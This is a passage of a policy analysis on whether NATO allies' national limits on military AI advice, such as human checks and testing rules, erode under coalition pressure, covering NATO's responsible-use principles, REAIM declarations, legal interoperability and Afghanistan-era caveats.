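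Trade research also separates standards for a product from standards for the process that makes it. Holzinger and Knill (2004) note that races to the top are more likely than races to the bottom for product standards. A government can refuse a car that pollutes too much, but it has more trouble refusing steel on the grounds that the mill was dirty. A test before purchase is like a product standard, since a ministry can refuse software that fails. The two-analyst rule is closer to a process standard, because a checked warning may read exactly like an unchecked one, and the state that does the checking bears the delay. If the comparison holds, cooperation should weaken human checks sooner than it weakens tests on purchased software.

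Allies also have a reason to help one another that competing exporters lack. A country may gain when strict rules burden a foreign competitor's factories, but it does not gain when an ally's headquarters works slowly in a war they are fighting together. Its partners could lend analysts or give the strict ally jobs that leave time for checking. However, secrecy can weaken national limits. Exporters can read a foreign emission standard, but allies may not know one another's classified instructions, so a government may drop its check because it wrongly believes everyone else has done so.

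Holzinger and Knill offer another explanation for why the expected race to the bottom has not appeared. They argue that international cooperation on rules may cancel out the downward pressure of competition. Cooperation within an alliance could therefore also produce common rules to resist the pressure it creates.

### Earlier writing on allies and AI

Several parts of the erosion argument are older than the American policies of 2026. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) divides allies into AI "haves" and "have-nots". The haves may have to do more of the work and may complain that the have-nots contribute too little. Lin-Greenberg compares this with the air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg also expects states that master military AI quickly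 to gain influence over an alliance's norms, standards and doctrine, even if they are weaker in other respects.

Lin-Greenberg does not claim that national limits erode. The have-nots in the article mostly lack money, skilled staff or suitable institutions, while a strict ally may have all of these and choose not to use the software in certain ways. The article also describes how public opposition could lead a government to restrict AI in joint operations. Germany or South Korea, for example, might object to an ally using AI-enabled weapons on its territory, and the cautious state would then limit what its partner can do.

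*AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (Hill, 2020) came closer to the idea of competitive pressure. Hill, who had just left the post of NATO's legal adviser, thought states might be reluctant to take positions on AI that would disadvantage those who obey the rules. But Hill worried mainly that disagreement would hamper cooperation. *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 essay in The National Interest, similarly warned that mismatches between partners' skills and capabilities could badly reduce a coalition's effectiveness.

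Other work from before the American change of policy was more hopeful. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found more agreement than disagreement in allies' views of military AI ethics. The allies agreed on following existing law, keeping people central and reducing risks throughout a system's life. These writers mostly expected the allies either to agree or to have trouble working together. The erosion view adds that states will resolve this trouble by loosening their rules.

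### Whether strict rules cost access or influence

The evidence for this premise is mostly indirect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which allies can use the AI models most capable of cyber operations. Washington could use this power to penalise an ally for strict rules, but no ally is publicly known to have lost access to a model for that reason. An ally could also lose access because of poor security or a trade dispute, and loosening its limits on AI advice would not help in those cases.

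How much a national limit hinders work with allies probably depends on the use. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) argues that allies will struggle to field interoperable systems unless they agree on a basic standard for specific military uses of AI. It predicts less disagreement over logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data than over targeting. Requiring a person to approve AI-drafted supply forecasts may cause no delay if the check is finished before the trucks are due to leave, but a state that requires an hour of checking before each strike may be left out of the operation.

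Researchers could test the premise by comparing allies of similar size and skill before and after one of them adopts a strict rule. If that ally kept its posts in joint headquarters, its share of important tasks and its supply of intelligence for several years, the premise would be false for that rule. If it lost them, researchers would still need to show that the rule was the cause, since allies also lose posts when they send fewer troops.

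### Whether the cost grows as more allies loosen their rules

This premise is plausible because a common standard usually becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Software and procedures built for quick decisions will suit a coalition better when nearly all its members decide quickly. However, Lin-Greenberg's prediction that states without AI will be less able to contribute depends on AI becoming necessary for warfighting. If AI only makes some tasks easier, a strict ally may lose little even when all its partners have loosened their rules.

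The disadvantage to C of keeping its limits might also not follow a straight line, as it does in the worked example. If one partner supplies nearly all the satellite images, only that partner's rules affect C, whatever A and B choose. The disadvantage could even shrink as more allies loosen their limits, because a commander with ten fast contingents can give the slow one work that is not urgent, while a commander with only two contingents may have to press both for speed.

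The American share is large. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, said that partners in NATO and Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) lacked America's resources, experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) adds that Stanley's office is helping allies avoid the Pentagon's mistakes, and suggests that allies who learn from it are likely to end up with the same systems and suppliers as the Pentagon. The article also notes that Ukraine has achieved a great deal with cheap systems that it improves every few weeks. A large AI budget is therefore a poor measure of a country's share in a particular operation, and the American share could be small in a mission made up mostly of European forces.

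Allies could use an exercise to test the premise that a contingent with a stricter rule loses more tasks as more of its partners work under looser ones. They would keep one contingent's rule the same, vary the number of partners with looser rules, and record which tasks the contingent received. If it lost the same tasks with two such partners as with eight, the result would count against the premise.

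### Whether allies value their limits less than the cost

Governments do not publish how much they value a limit, and opinion surveys are a rough guide. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. But a 2018 survey found less trust in AI in the United States than in several allied countries. In it, 25 percent of Americans and 21 percent of Canadians trusted AI, compared with 34 percent of Spaniards, 40 percent of Poles and 43 percent of Turks. These surveys are old and neither asked about advice to commanders, but they suggest that allies would not all relax their limits at the same point.

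At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending signed a declaration on how to govern the technology, but the United States and China did not. Waldersee, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. This fits the premise if those countries feared losing American goodwill, but they may also have wanted to wait until Washington's position was clearer. The countries that did sign were willing to differ from the United States, at least on paper.

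Some allies may have no limit to weaken. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the American Council on Foreign Relations, describes states deploying military AI under a patchwork of policies, if any. A country that has never had a rule on planning staffs' use of language models does not weaken a limit by adopting an ally's software.

A limit's value can also change. Hill warned that allies might see AI-driven acceleration as a way around the North Atlantic Council's political control and its consensus rule, and that this could lead to a backlash against military AI. A parliament might value a human check far more after a disastrous strike based on bad advice. The premise would be false if allies kept their limits for a long time while clearly losing tasks or access because of them. A few holdouts would not refute it, because C also holds in the worked example.

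### Whether one ally's concession leads to another's

This premise has the least evidence, since there is no well-documented case of one ally loosening a rule on AI advice because another did. Two allies that loosen their rules in the same year may both be reacting to the same enemy. Lin-Greenberg recounts a similar case from the 1970s, when improvements in the Soviet-led forces cut the expected preparation time for an attack from 30 days to 14, and the time NATO's leaders would have to decide from a week to four days. The allies responded together by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for political approval.

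In a real sequence, B would keep its rule under the original pressure and loosen it only after A loosened its own, and B's officials would point to tasks or access that B lost in between. If A's change put the remaining allies at no greater disadvantage, the premise would be false.

Strict allies can also respond by working with each other. The German Marshall Fund warns that conflicting standards could split the transatlantic defence technology industry into separate groups, and ICDS wants Europeans to build their own entire AI ecosystem. If A, B and C in the worked example formed a group with its own command software and did most of their planning together, the lax partner's rules would affect only the operations they shared with it, and A's loss might drop below 5. The strict allies would keep their limits, but the allies would be less able to fight together. The erosion argument is strongest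 when strict states cannot leave the shared system or cannot afford a second one.

### Consequences an ally never authorised

An ally can keep its limit and still suffer the consequences of a partner's looser rule. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) makes this argument about autonomous weapons. Three allies link their systems in a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. One requires a person to authorise every attack. Another lets machines attack on their own inside a pre-approved area. The third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation.

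If the systems act faster than people can review, the attack may happen under the most permissive of these rules. The cautious ally then learns that it took part in a strike its own rules would have forbidden, and the whole coalition faces the enemy's response. A coalition has a commander to make such decisions, but Oktenli argues that acting at machine speed leaves the commander no time to decide. The allies have not agreed in advance whether responsibility would fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attack. Oktenli proposes that the strictest declared threshold should govern.

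A smaller ally can also be the permissive one. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli argues that an ally under American protection could use an autonomous system in a way that escalates a conflict, leaving the United States to face the consequences of a decision it never made. American, British and Australian forces tested about thirty autonomous capabilities together in February 2026, and their navies had shown in earlier exercises that they could control one another's autonomous systems. Oktenli gives no case in which such a system has drawn an ally into a conflict, and says the problem is not yet a live crisis.

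Less of this argument applies to advice, because a person still has to act on it. If a shared system recommends a strike, the cautious ally's officer can refuse to fire, and its government can withhold its aircraft. This protection is weaker when there is less time to decide. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a target is much closer to the case Oktenli describes than a staff with a week to discuss a plan. Allies could measure this in exercises by recording how often a cautious contingent managed to stop or change an AI-proposed action before its partners carried it out. If it nearly always managed to, Oktenli's argument would have little force for advice.

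An ally acting alone can still create a commitment for its partners. Suppose an ally accepts an AI warning of an attack without checking it and moves missile batteries to the border that night. The neighbour sees the batteries and puts its own forces on alert. The next morning, the two analysts in the cautious state's capital find that the warning was wrong. NATO's consensus rule has kept the alliance from formally approving any action, but the cautious state's ministers still face a neighbour whose forces are on alert.

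This is not erosion, because the two-analyst rule is still in force and the cautious state did not use the unchecked warning. It could lead to erosion, though, by making the rule seem less worthwhile. In the worked example, C keeps its limit because it values the limit at 12 and loses 9 by keeping it. Suppose a third of that value came from staying out of conflicts that begin with bad advice. If C's partners could draw it into such conflicts anyway, the limit would be worth only 8 to C, and C would give way too.

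## The view that NATO can hold a common minimum

In the worked example, strict allies relax their limits because part of the coalition works under looser rules. A common minimum would remove that pressure for everything it covers. If every ally had a person check AI-drafted plans, no ally would fall behind its partners by doing so. NATO already has a candidate, the six Principles of Responsible Use it adopted in October 2021. They can serve as a minimum only if they require something specific and allies follow them even when that is inconvenient.

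### Why safeguards might help allies work together

Before NATO adopted the principles, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that allies needed them to fight together. Developers settle ethical questions early, when they decide how to label data, which data to use and what counts as an acceptable result. If each government gives its own answers, one ally may arrive at a joint operation with a system that another cannot use. On this view, safeguards are part of interoperability, because a staff officer has more reason to trust a partner's AI-drafted plan after learning how the partner tested the model.

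Different rules can also cause resentment. CSET warns that if some allies set stricter limits on what they contribute to an operation, the others may feel they are taking on more of the danger. The French general Denis Mercier, then head of NATO's transformation command, said in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together".

Shared tests could also save time. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (autumn 2024), Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's responsible AI director, said that if an ally certified a model through a process that matched the American one, the Pentagon might not have to repeat the work. Suppose five allies buy the same model and a full test takes one team three months. Five separate tests would take 15 team-months. If one ally ran the full test and the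 other four each spent two weeks trying the model on their own data, the total would be about five team-months. A strict ally could then keep its testing rule and still field the model about as soon as its partners.

If the five allies accept one another's tests and one of them tests carelessly, all five end up with a poorly tested model, and a supplier in a hurry will take its product to that ally first. The allies would need to agree on a pass mark and see one another's results.

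Supporters also point to NATO's long record of setting standards. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, cites decades of common standards for air defence, maritime awareness and data formats. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO applies the same rigour to AI before the technology outpaces the rules.

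The comparison works better for data than for judgment. Engineers in two countries will agree on whether a cartridge fits a rifle's chamber, but two headquarters could argue for years about how much human judgment is "appropriate". In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) want armed forces to agree on terms for military AI first. NATO has made progress on the parts that are easier to measure. In August 2025 it described a Data Quality Framework that gives its own bodies and the allies a common method for rating data on accuracy, completeness, timeliness and other qualities. If a planning model relied on week-old reports, that data could fail on timeliness regardless of its users' views on ethics.

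### The six principles applied to one case

Suppose a NATO headquarters has to reinforce a border region. Its staff give a language model the Council's objective, the latest intelligence reports and a list of available units. The model ranks three courses of action: send air defences first, move an armoured brigade by rail, or hold the forces back. It ranks sending air defences highest. NATO's 2021 AI strategy applies the six principles to all types of AI, so they cover this model although it only gives advice.

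Lawfulness means developing and using the model in line with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict. A legal adviser would have to strike out a plan that sent the brigade through a neutral country without its consent. The principle does not specify whose national law applies when officers from twelve countries share the ranking, and it does not rule out plans that are lawful but bad.

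The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The commander is accountable for the choice, and the headquarters should be able to name whoever approved it. The principle does not specify whether the commander must read the two lower-ranked options, or how long the staff must spend on the top-ranked one.

Under explainability and traceability, the model must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or a member state must have ways to verify it. Source citations would help. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by Allied Command Transformation, NATO's command for developing new capabilities, describes AIDA, an assistant that answers staff questions on a classified network and cites the documents it used. With citations, an officer might notice that the ranking relied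 on an old report about the railway, but would still not know how much weight the model gave that report. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, and the principle does not specify whether such an explanation is enough. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a briefing by a NATO adviser, lists the "black box" problem among the main challenges because it affects whether decision-makers trust AI.

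Reliability is the most demanding principle. The model needs an explicit, well-defined use, and its owners must test it within that use throughout its life. A model that passed its tests on supply routes would need new tests before it ranked courses of action. But the principle sets no pass mark, so two allies could choose different tests, get different results and both comply. This kind of advice is also hard to score. Testers can count how often software mistakes a truck for a tank, but they can't rerun a crisis to learn whether another course of action would have worked better. They could compare the model's rankings with those of experienced planners, or check whether the rankings change when they shuffle the reports it receives.

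Governability requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the model off. If the model began to recommend attacks when the staff had asked only about defence, the staff would have to be able to stop it and carry on planning, so they would need officers who can still plan without it. The principle does not specify who may switch the model off in a shared headquarters. It could be the commander alone, or also a contingent whose government has lost confidence in the model.

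The bias mitigation principle requires proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, which the strategy explains in terms of personal traits such as gender and ethnicity. A model that ranks plans is more likely to be biased towards plans that resemble its training material. If most of that material came from American exercises, the model might give high rankings to plans that depend on aircraft a mainly European force does not have. The principle is broad enough to cover this bias, but it requires steps rather than a particular result.

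The two-analyst rule is consistent with all six principles, but none of them requires it. A headquarters could have one officer spend a minute on the ranking and still claim to have used appropriate care.

### Who has to follow the principles

In the 2021 strategy, the allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider for deployment follows the principles. The strategy calls the principles a baseline, and they do not supersede existing national or international obligations, so a stricter ally can keep its own rules. The principles still apply to an ally with looser rules, but the strategy does not appoint anyone to decide whether an ally has fallen below them.

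The commitment also applies only to whoever develops or deploys a system. In the hypothetical border warning, that is the ally whose language model wrote the text. The state whose ministers read the warning has no clear duty under the principles to ask how it was produced. This would matter little if every ally followed the principles strictly, but if one did not, another state could bypass its own limits by relying on that ally's advice.

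NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. Under NATO's terms for the board, people who own AI projects in NATO's own staffs and agencies periodically assess their own projects against the principles, and they must comply with a certification standard "once issued". But member states can choose whether to use the board's toolkits.

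A NATO headquarters would therefore complete a self-assessment of the model that ranks plans, but a national headquarters might not. Even in NATO, the officer who fills in the form may be the one who wants the model ready for next month's exercise. The board's terms also forbid it to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, and Allied Command Transformation, which promotes AI across NATO, co-chairs it. The board is not an independent inspector, though involving the people who build these systems has some value because they know where the systems fail.

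NATO handles secrecy and cyber security more strictly. MRU (2026), a study from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, explains that a designated authority must certify that a system meets NATO's security requirements before anyone may deploy it on NATO-controlled infrastructure. NATO can therefore hold a binding minimum when the allies want one. A weak password policy could keep the ranking model off the network, but if nobody had tested its rankings, the only consequence might be an unfavourable answer on a form that the project's owner completed.

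In July 2024, NATO revised its AI strategy, keeping all six principles and calling it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible". It plans to build AI into allied forces through measurable steps and commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, which sets military targets for members. For testing and certification, it plans only a "baseline recommendation" of best practices. Allies may therefore be held more firmly to adopting AI quickly than to testing it well.

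### The missing certification standard

After NATO announced the principles, David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging technology, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that principles "need to be verifiable as well". He described a network of test centres where allies could check AI against agreed protocols. In February 2023 NATO announced that the review board had begun work on a certification standard that would turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. The board was due to finish the standard by the end of that year.

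The public record does not show that NATO ever issued the standard or assessed a system against it. Nguyen's May 2024 briefing lists the alliance's main technology policies since 2021, but not the standard. It describes writing standards and assessments as part of the board's job. Two months later, the revised strategy listed a "growing range of standards" among the results the allies still wanted. NATO may be keeping a standard internal, as it does with some of its guidance. Johnson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon and NATO had jointly developed a NATO version of the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, an interactive checklist for project managers, and that this version was not public.

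An unpublished standard could still guide NATO's staff, but it would build less of the trust that supporters expect from common rules, because outside experts could not judge whether it was strict and parliaments could not ask why a particular system had passed. Even with a published standard, a team could follow every step and still produce a model that ranks plans badly, because the board's terms call for a process standard, which covers how a team develops and manages a system.

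Allied Command Transformation reports that it develops all its AI applications for wargaming in line with the principles, including language models that simulate enemies and help players with difficult decisions. It is also developing software called Political-Military Assisted Decision Making, which would monitor information around the clock for early signs of risk to NATO. A published assessment of that software would be a good test of the common minimum, especially if the assessors found a fault and delayed the software's use, but no such case is publicly known.

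### How the principles spread among allies

The principles are better evidence that cooperation can raise standards among allies. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside Pentagon advisers, spent 15 months drafting principles for military AI and consulted officials from close partner countries. The Pentagon adopted five in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the first, which requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO used the same phrase in its own principles, twenty months after the Pentagon, and repeated the American ideas of defined uses, steps against unintended bias and the ability to deactivate a system. Its main addition was a separate principle of lawfulness.

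The Pentagon also promoted its approach through the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum it convened in September 2020 where 13 countries, including non-NATO members such as Japan and Israel, discussed responsible military AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by May 2021. CSET found that many allies were trying to emulate the Pentagon's principles or to distinguish their own from them, and suggested that some smaller allies were waiting for a common text before writing theirs. Britain published five principles for defence AI in June 2022, eight months after NATO published its own. They cover human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

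This sequence fits the idea that a powerful ally with relatively strict rules can lead others to raise their standards, but does not prove it. Allies with similar laws could have reached similar principles separately, as France's 2019 principles suggest. The identical wording in the American and NATO texts is stronger evidence of influence than the general resemblance between the NATO and British ones.

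NATO has also influenced allies' principles more than their procedures. In 2021 CSET described German and Dutch thinking on responsible military AI as being at an early stage. Five years after NATO adopted the principles, neither country has published a testing procedure like Britain's JSP 936. An ally can turn general principles into required steps, but NATO membership alone has not led most of the allies compared here to do so.

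### What the American change does to a consensus

ICDS points out that the allies' unity on responsible AI depended on American leadership. New American policies put that unity in doubt, but NATO's consensus rule prevents the United States from repealing the principles alone. The rule also lets the United States block a stricter version, such as one requiring a certificate for planning software. If the common minimum weakens, the allies are therefore more likely to leave the principles unenforced than to repeal them.

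Washington may also see no need for a repeal. Memorandum 11 requires testing and keeps commanders accountable, which fits the principles of reliability and responsibility. The waiver board fits less well, since an official could use it to drop a test that the reliability principle seems to require. The Pentagon could reply that the remaining tests are sufficient, and nobody at NATO has the authority to overrule it. The principles can survive a large change in American policy partly because they contain so few specific requirements.

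The signs from 2026 are mixed. In July, NATO leaders said in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models", but did not mention responsible use. The declaration is short and covers AI in half a sentence, so the omission may mean little. But ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) reports that one of the European allies' main aims at the summit was to avoid a public argument with the United States. Governments with that aim would be unlikely to press Washington over the testing of planning software.

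Other parts of the alliance still use the principles. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups, names them as a guide in its *Responsible Investment Strategy* (June 2026). The Pentagon has also kept its own AI ethical principles. CDAO, its digital and AI office, offers an "AI Assurance" toolkit that helps teams check their projects against those principles. The description of another version, titled "Responsible AI", mentions help with "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the description of the AI Assurance version mentions only potential risks. The difference is small, and project teams may be answering the same questions. If the questions do change, that could matter to NATO, because the Pentagon and NATO developed the alliance's toolkit from the American one.

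### A minimum without Washington

Allies could build on a text from outside NATO, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including most NATO members, and it explicitly covers decision support. Endorsing states undertake to test AI within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train personnel to recognise automation bias. In the ranking case, the officers would have to learn why they might accept the model's first choice too easily, which NATO's six principles do not specifically require.

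The declaration is not legally binding, and no body checks whether states comply. The United States is not known to have withdrawn its support, but it created the declaration and led the work on it, so other states would have to take over if the United States lost interest.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each has produced a non-binding text. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) counted the second summit, in Seoul, among signs of noteworthy progress in 2024. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

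| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes, as its sponsor | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Some governments endorsed the 2026 text late. Waldersee counted 35 signatories out of 85 countries on the day, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, counted 40 three weeks later. The official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey. The eight members not on the list are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia,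 Montenegro and North Macedonia.

Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had reasons to avoid both new restrictions and a disagreement with Washington. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. An adviser to the process told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in this text.

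Those policies deal with AI advice more directly than NATO's principles do. According to REAIM (2026), decision support should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The text only invites states to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, certify it where appropriate, train staff before operational use and keep audit trails. For the ranking model, an audit trail could include the staff's question, the reports the model received, its ranking and the name of the officer who approved the plan. Investigators could then see whether the commander had looked at the second option. As in NATO's principles, the required degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances.

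The signatories also left out proposals that would have made the process more durable. *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), a report by a commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up, made five core recommendations. RSIS found that the 2026 text reflects two of them. The text omits the other three: a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The summit also ended with no indication of whether there would be another.

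European law offers no ready substitute for a common NATO minimum. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, finds no binding legislation on the use of AI in armed conflict in the EU or internationally. A separate European system would also have to fit with NATO's. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* treats unmanaged divergence between the NATO and EU approaches as a greater danger than competition between them.

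The 24 allies could still make a more specific agreement among themselves. NATO's standardisation agreements offer a partial model, because each ally decides whether to ratify one and may record reservations. The 24 could agree, for instance, not to act on an AI-ranked plan without an audit trail and a named responsible officer. They could also accept one another's test results to save time. The agreement would not bind the United States, but American officers who wanted those allies to approve a plan quickly would have a reason to supply the audit trail.

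In the worked example, an agreement like this could stop the first concession even if the lax partner stayed out. A gives way because it would lose 6 by keeping its limit, which it values at 5. If breaking a promise to B and C would also lose A 2 in trust, A would lose 7 by giving way. A would then keep its limit, and B and C would keep theirs.

The promise can have this effect only if B and C would notice A breaking it. A could keep the audit trail for routine plans and quietly skip it for urgent ones. The 2026 text encourages states to share information about their policies and oversight, but only where this is consistent with national security. A government could use that exception to withhold the records its partners would need to detect a breach.

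## The view that each ally can keep its own limits

On the fourth view, allies don't need a shared promise. Each keeps its own rules, tells its partners what they are and expects commanders to plan around the differences. Allies have long fought together on these terms. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) noted that the United States had stayed out of four major treaties on the law of war, including the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Of its 27 NATO partners at the time, 21 had joined all four, and they still fought beside the Americans in Afghanistan.

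### How legal interoperability works

Legal interoperability means managing differences in allies' legal duties so that the allies can still operate together. Goddard, a barrister in the Royal Navy, sees responsibility as the first difficulty. A state is nearly always responsible for what its own forces do, even when they serve under a foreign commander. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq to the Netherlands, although a British headquarters had operational control of them. The Dutch government had kept full command and set its own rules on the use of force.

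A state is not generally responsible for what its partners do. It can become responsible if it knowingly helps a partner break international law, for example by lending a base or sharing intelligence, but only if the act would be unlawful for both of them. So no general rule forbids a state from fighting alongside a partner with looser rules.

This gives a cautious state a legal reason to check AI advice, but little power over its partners. If a Dutch gun crew fires at a target that an American model picked, the Netherlands is responsible for the shot, so it has reason to check the target. But a rule like the two-analyst check is usually national policy, not international law, so a partner that has no such rule isn't acting unlawfully just by skipping the check.

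Allies can disagree even when they have signed the same treaties. Goddard describes differences in how they interpret the law, how they apply it to the facts and how much risk they will accept of a court later ruling against them. For instance, the United States treats things that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic ones, as lawful targets, but many of its allies do not.

A coalition could apply the strictest ally's rule to everyone or let each ally follow its own. Under the strictest rule, commanders learn only one set of rules, but some units must forgo actions that their own governments consider lawful. If each ally follows its own rule, commanders find it harder to predict what a given unit will do. Most coalitions choose an arrangement between the two.

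Suppose a coalition considers bombing an oil refinery whose profits pay for the enemy's war. Its lawyers have already drawn up a matrix, a table of each ally's position on issues likely to come up. It shows that American forces may attack the refinery but a second ally's forces may not, so the commander gives the mission to American aircraft. If those aircraft need to refuel from one of the second ally's tanker aircraft, the plan also goes to that ally's red-card holder, an officer who can refuse a mission on behalf of their government. The officer needs the intelligence behind the plan and advice from a national lawyer. Goddard notes that the commander and the red-card holders usually consider a target at the same time, which limits the delay.

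The red card has worked even against NATO's top commander. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo so that Russia could not reinforce a unit there. As Auerswald and Saideman recount in *NATO at War* (2014), the British general Mike Jackson refused. Clark appealed to the head of Britain's armed forces, but the refusal stood.

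All these tools depend on commanders and their lawyers understanding the differences in advance. That can be hard even within one country. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* (2026), the American naval lawyer Kathy Paradis describes confusion during the fighting against the Houthis over who could attack targets on land, and when. The confusion caused unnecessary delays, even though all the forces answered to the same government.

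### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO's mission in Afghanistan is the best-documented test of whether national limits survive a long joint operation. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, covers the mission from 2003 to 2009 and draws on about 85 interviews with senior officers and officials. NATO's commanders knew of 50 to 80 national limits, called caveats. Nobody knew how many unwritten ones there were, because some came to light only when a contingent turned down a request. Saideman and Auerswald rated the contingents of at least 500 soldiers, mainly by whether they could leave their assigned area and take part in offensive operations.

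| Caveats | Contingents |
|---|---|
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain, Turkey |
| Medium | Australia, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Medium, then loose | Canada, France |
| Loose | Denmark, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

The caveats seriously hampered the coalition. In spring 2006 rioters attacked a Norwegian team in the northern city of Meymana, and the team called for help. The nearest forces, most of them German, could not leave their own area. British troops eventually came to help. German trainers embedded in Afghan army units stayed behind whenever those units went to fight outside the north. French trainers could go along after a phone call to Paris, but once in 2008 the call made them about a day late for an important operation. General John Craddock, then NATO's top commander, said the caveats increased the risk to every soldier in the country.

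Strict allies also lost standing because of their caveats, and other contingents derided them as "rations consumers". Saideman and Auerswald concluded that Canada had more influence in the mission than Germany, though Germany had more troops, because Canadian soldiers did what NATO asked. This is the best evidence so far for the first premise of the erosion argument, that strict rules reduce an ally's influence.

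Despite these problems, governments rarely loosened their caveats. American, British and Canadian officials spent years urging their allies to lift them, and several NATO summits dealt with the subject, but only two of the sixteen contingents moved to a looser category. Saideman and Auerswald trace most caveats to domestic politics. In a coalition government, the party least keen on a deployment can demand conditions for its consent, and any later change needs its consent again. Of the countries that had coalition governments throughout, only Denmark had loose caveats. Auerswald and Saideman add that NATO needs to let members opt out, because members that could not do so would vote against most missions.

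Canada loosened its caveats in 2005. Until then, its officers had to ask Ottawa before any riskier operation, and an answer could take a day or more. General Rick Hillier had faced these limits as the NATO commander in Kabul, where he needed a Canadian colonel's agreement to use Canadian troops. When he became head of Canada's armed forces, he let officers in the field act first and explain later.

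France followed in 2007, when Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac as president. Chirac had kept the main French force in Kabul, where there was little fighting. Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO and saw that it depended on a greater effort in Afghanistan, so he moved troops to a more dangerous area in the east.

Both changes were repeals, and allied pressure alone does not explain either. Hillier changed the Canadian rules because of his experience in earlier missions, though he gained much of it working in coalitions. The French case is closer to what the erosion view predicts, since Sarkozy gave up a limit to gain standing among allies, but Chirac had kept that limit for years despite the same loss of standing. The loosening was also not permanent in Canada, which by 2011 was planning to move its soldiers out of combat and into training, with heavy restrictions.

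An American offensive in the south pushed insurgents into the German sector, and their attacks there led Germany to partly repeal its caveats in 2009. The defence minister lifted some limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons without telling the parliamentary defence committee, whose members found out in July. In September an airstrike near Kunduz killed more than a hundred civilians, and Saideman and Auerswald think German forces probably then returned to their old restraint in practice.

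Some caveats also weakened without anyone changing them. Colonel Roger Housen, who commanded the Belgian contingent in 2003 and 2004, had orders to use Belgian troops only at Kabul's airport and NATO's headquarters. He also had to collect heavy weapons from Afghan factions in the dangerous Panjshir Valley, and no ally would provide guards. The defence minister refused him an exception, but Housen took Belgian soldiers anyway. The Belgian government had no means of monitoring him and would have found out only if someone had died.

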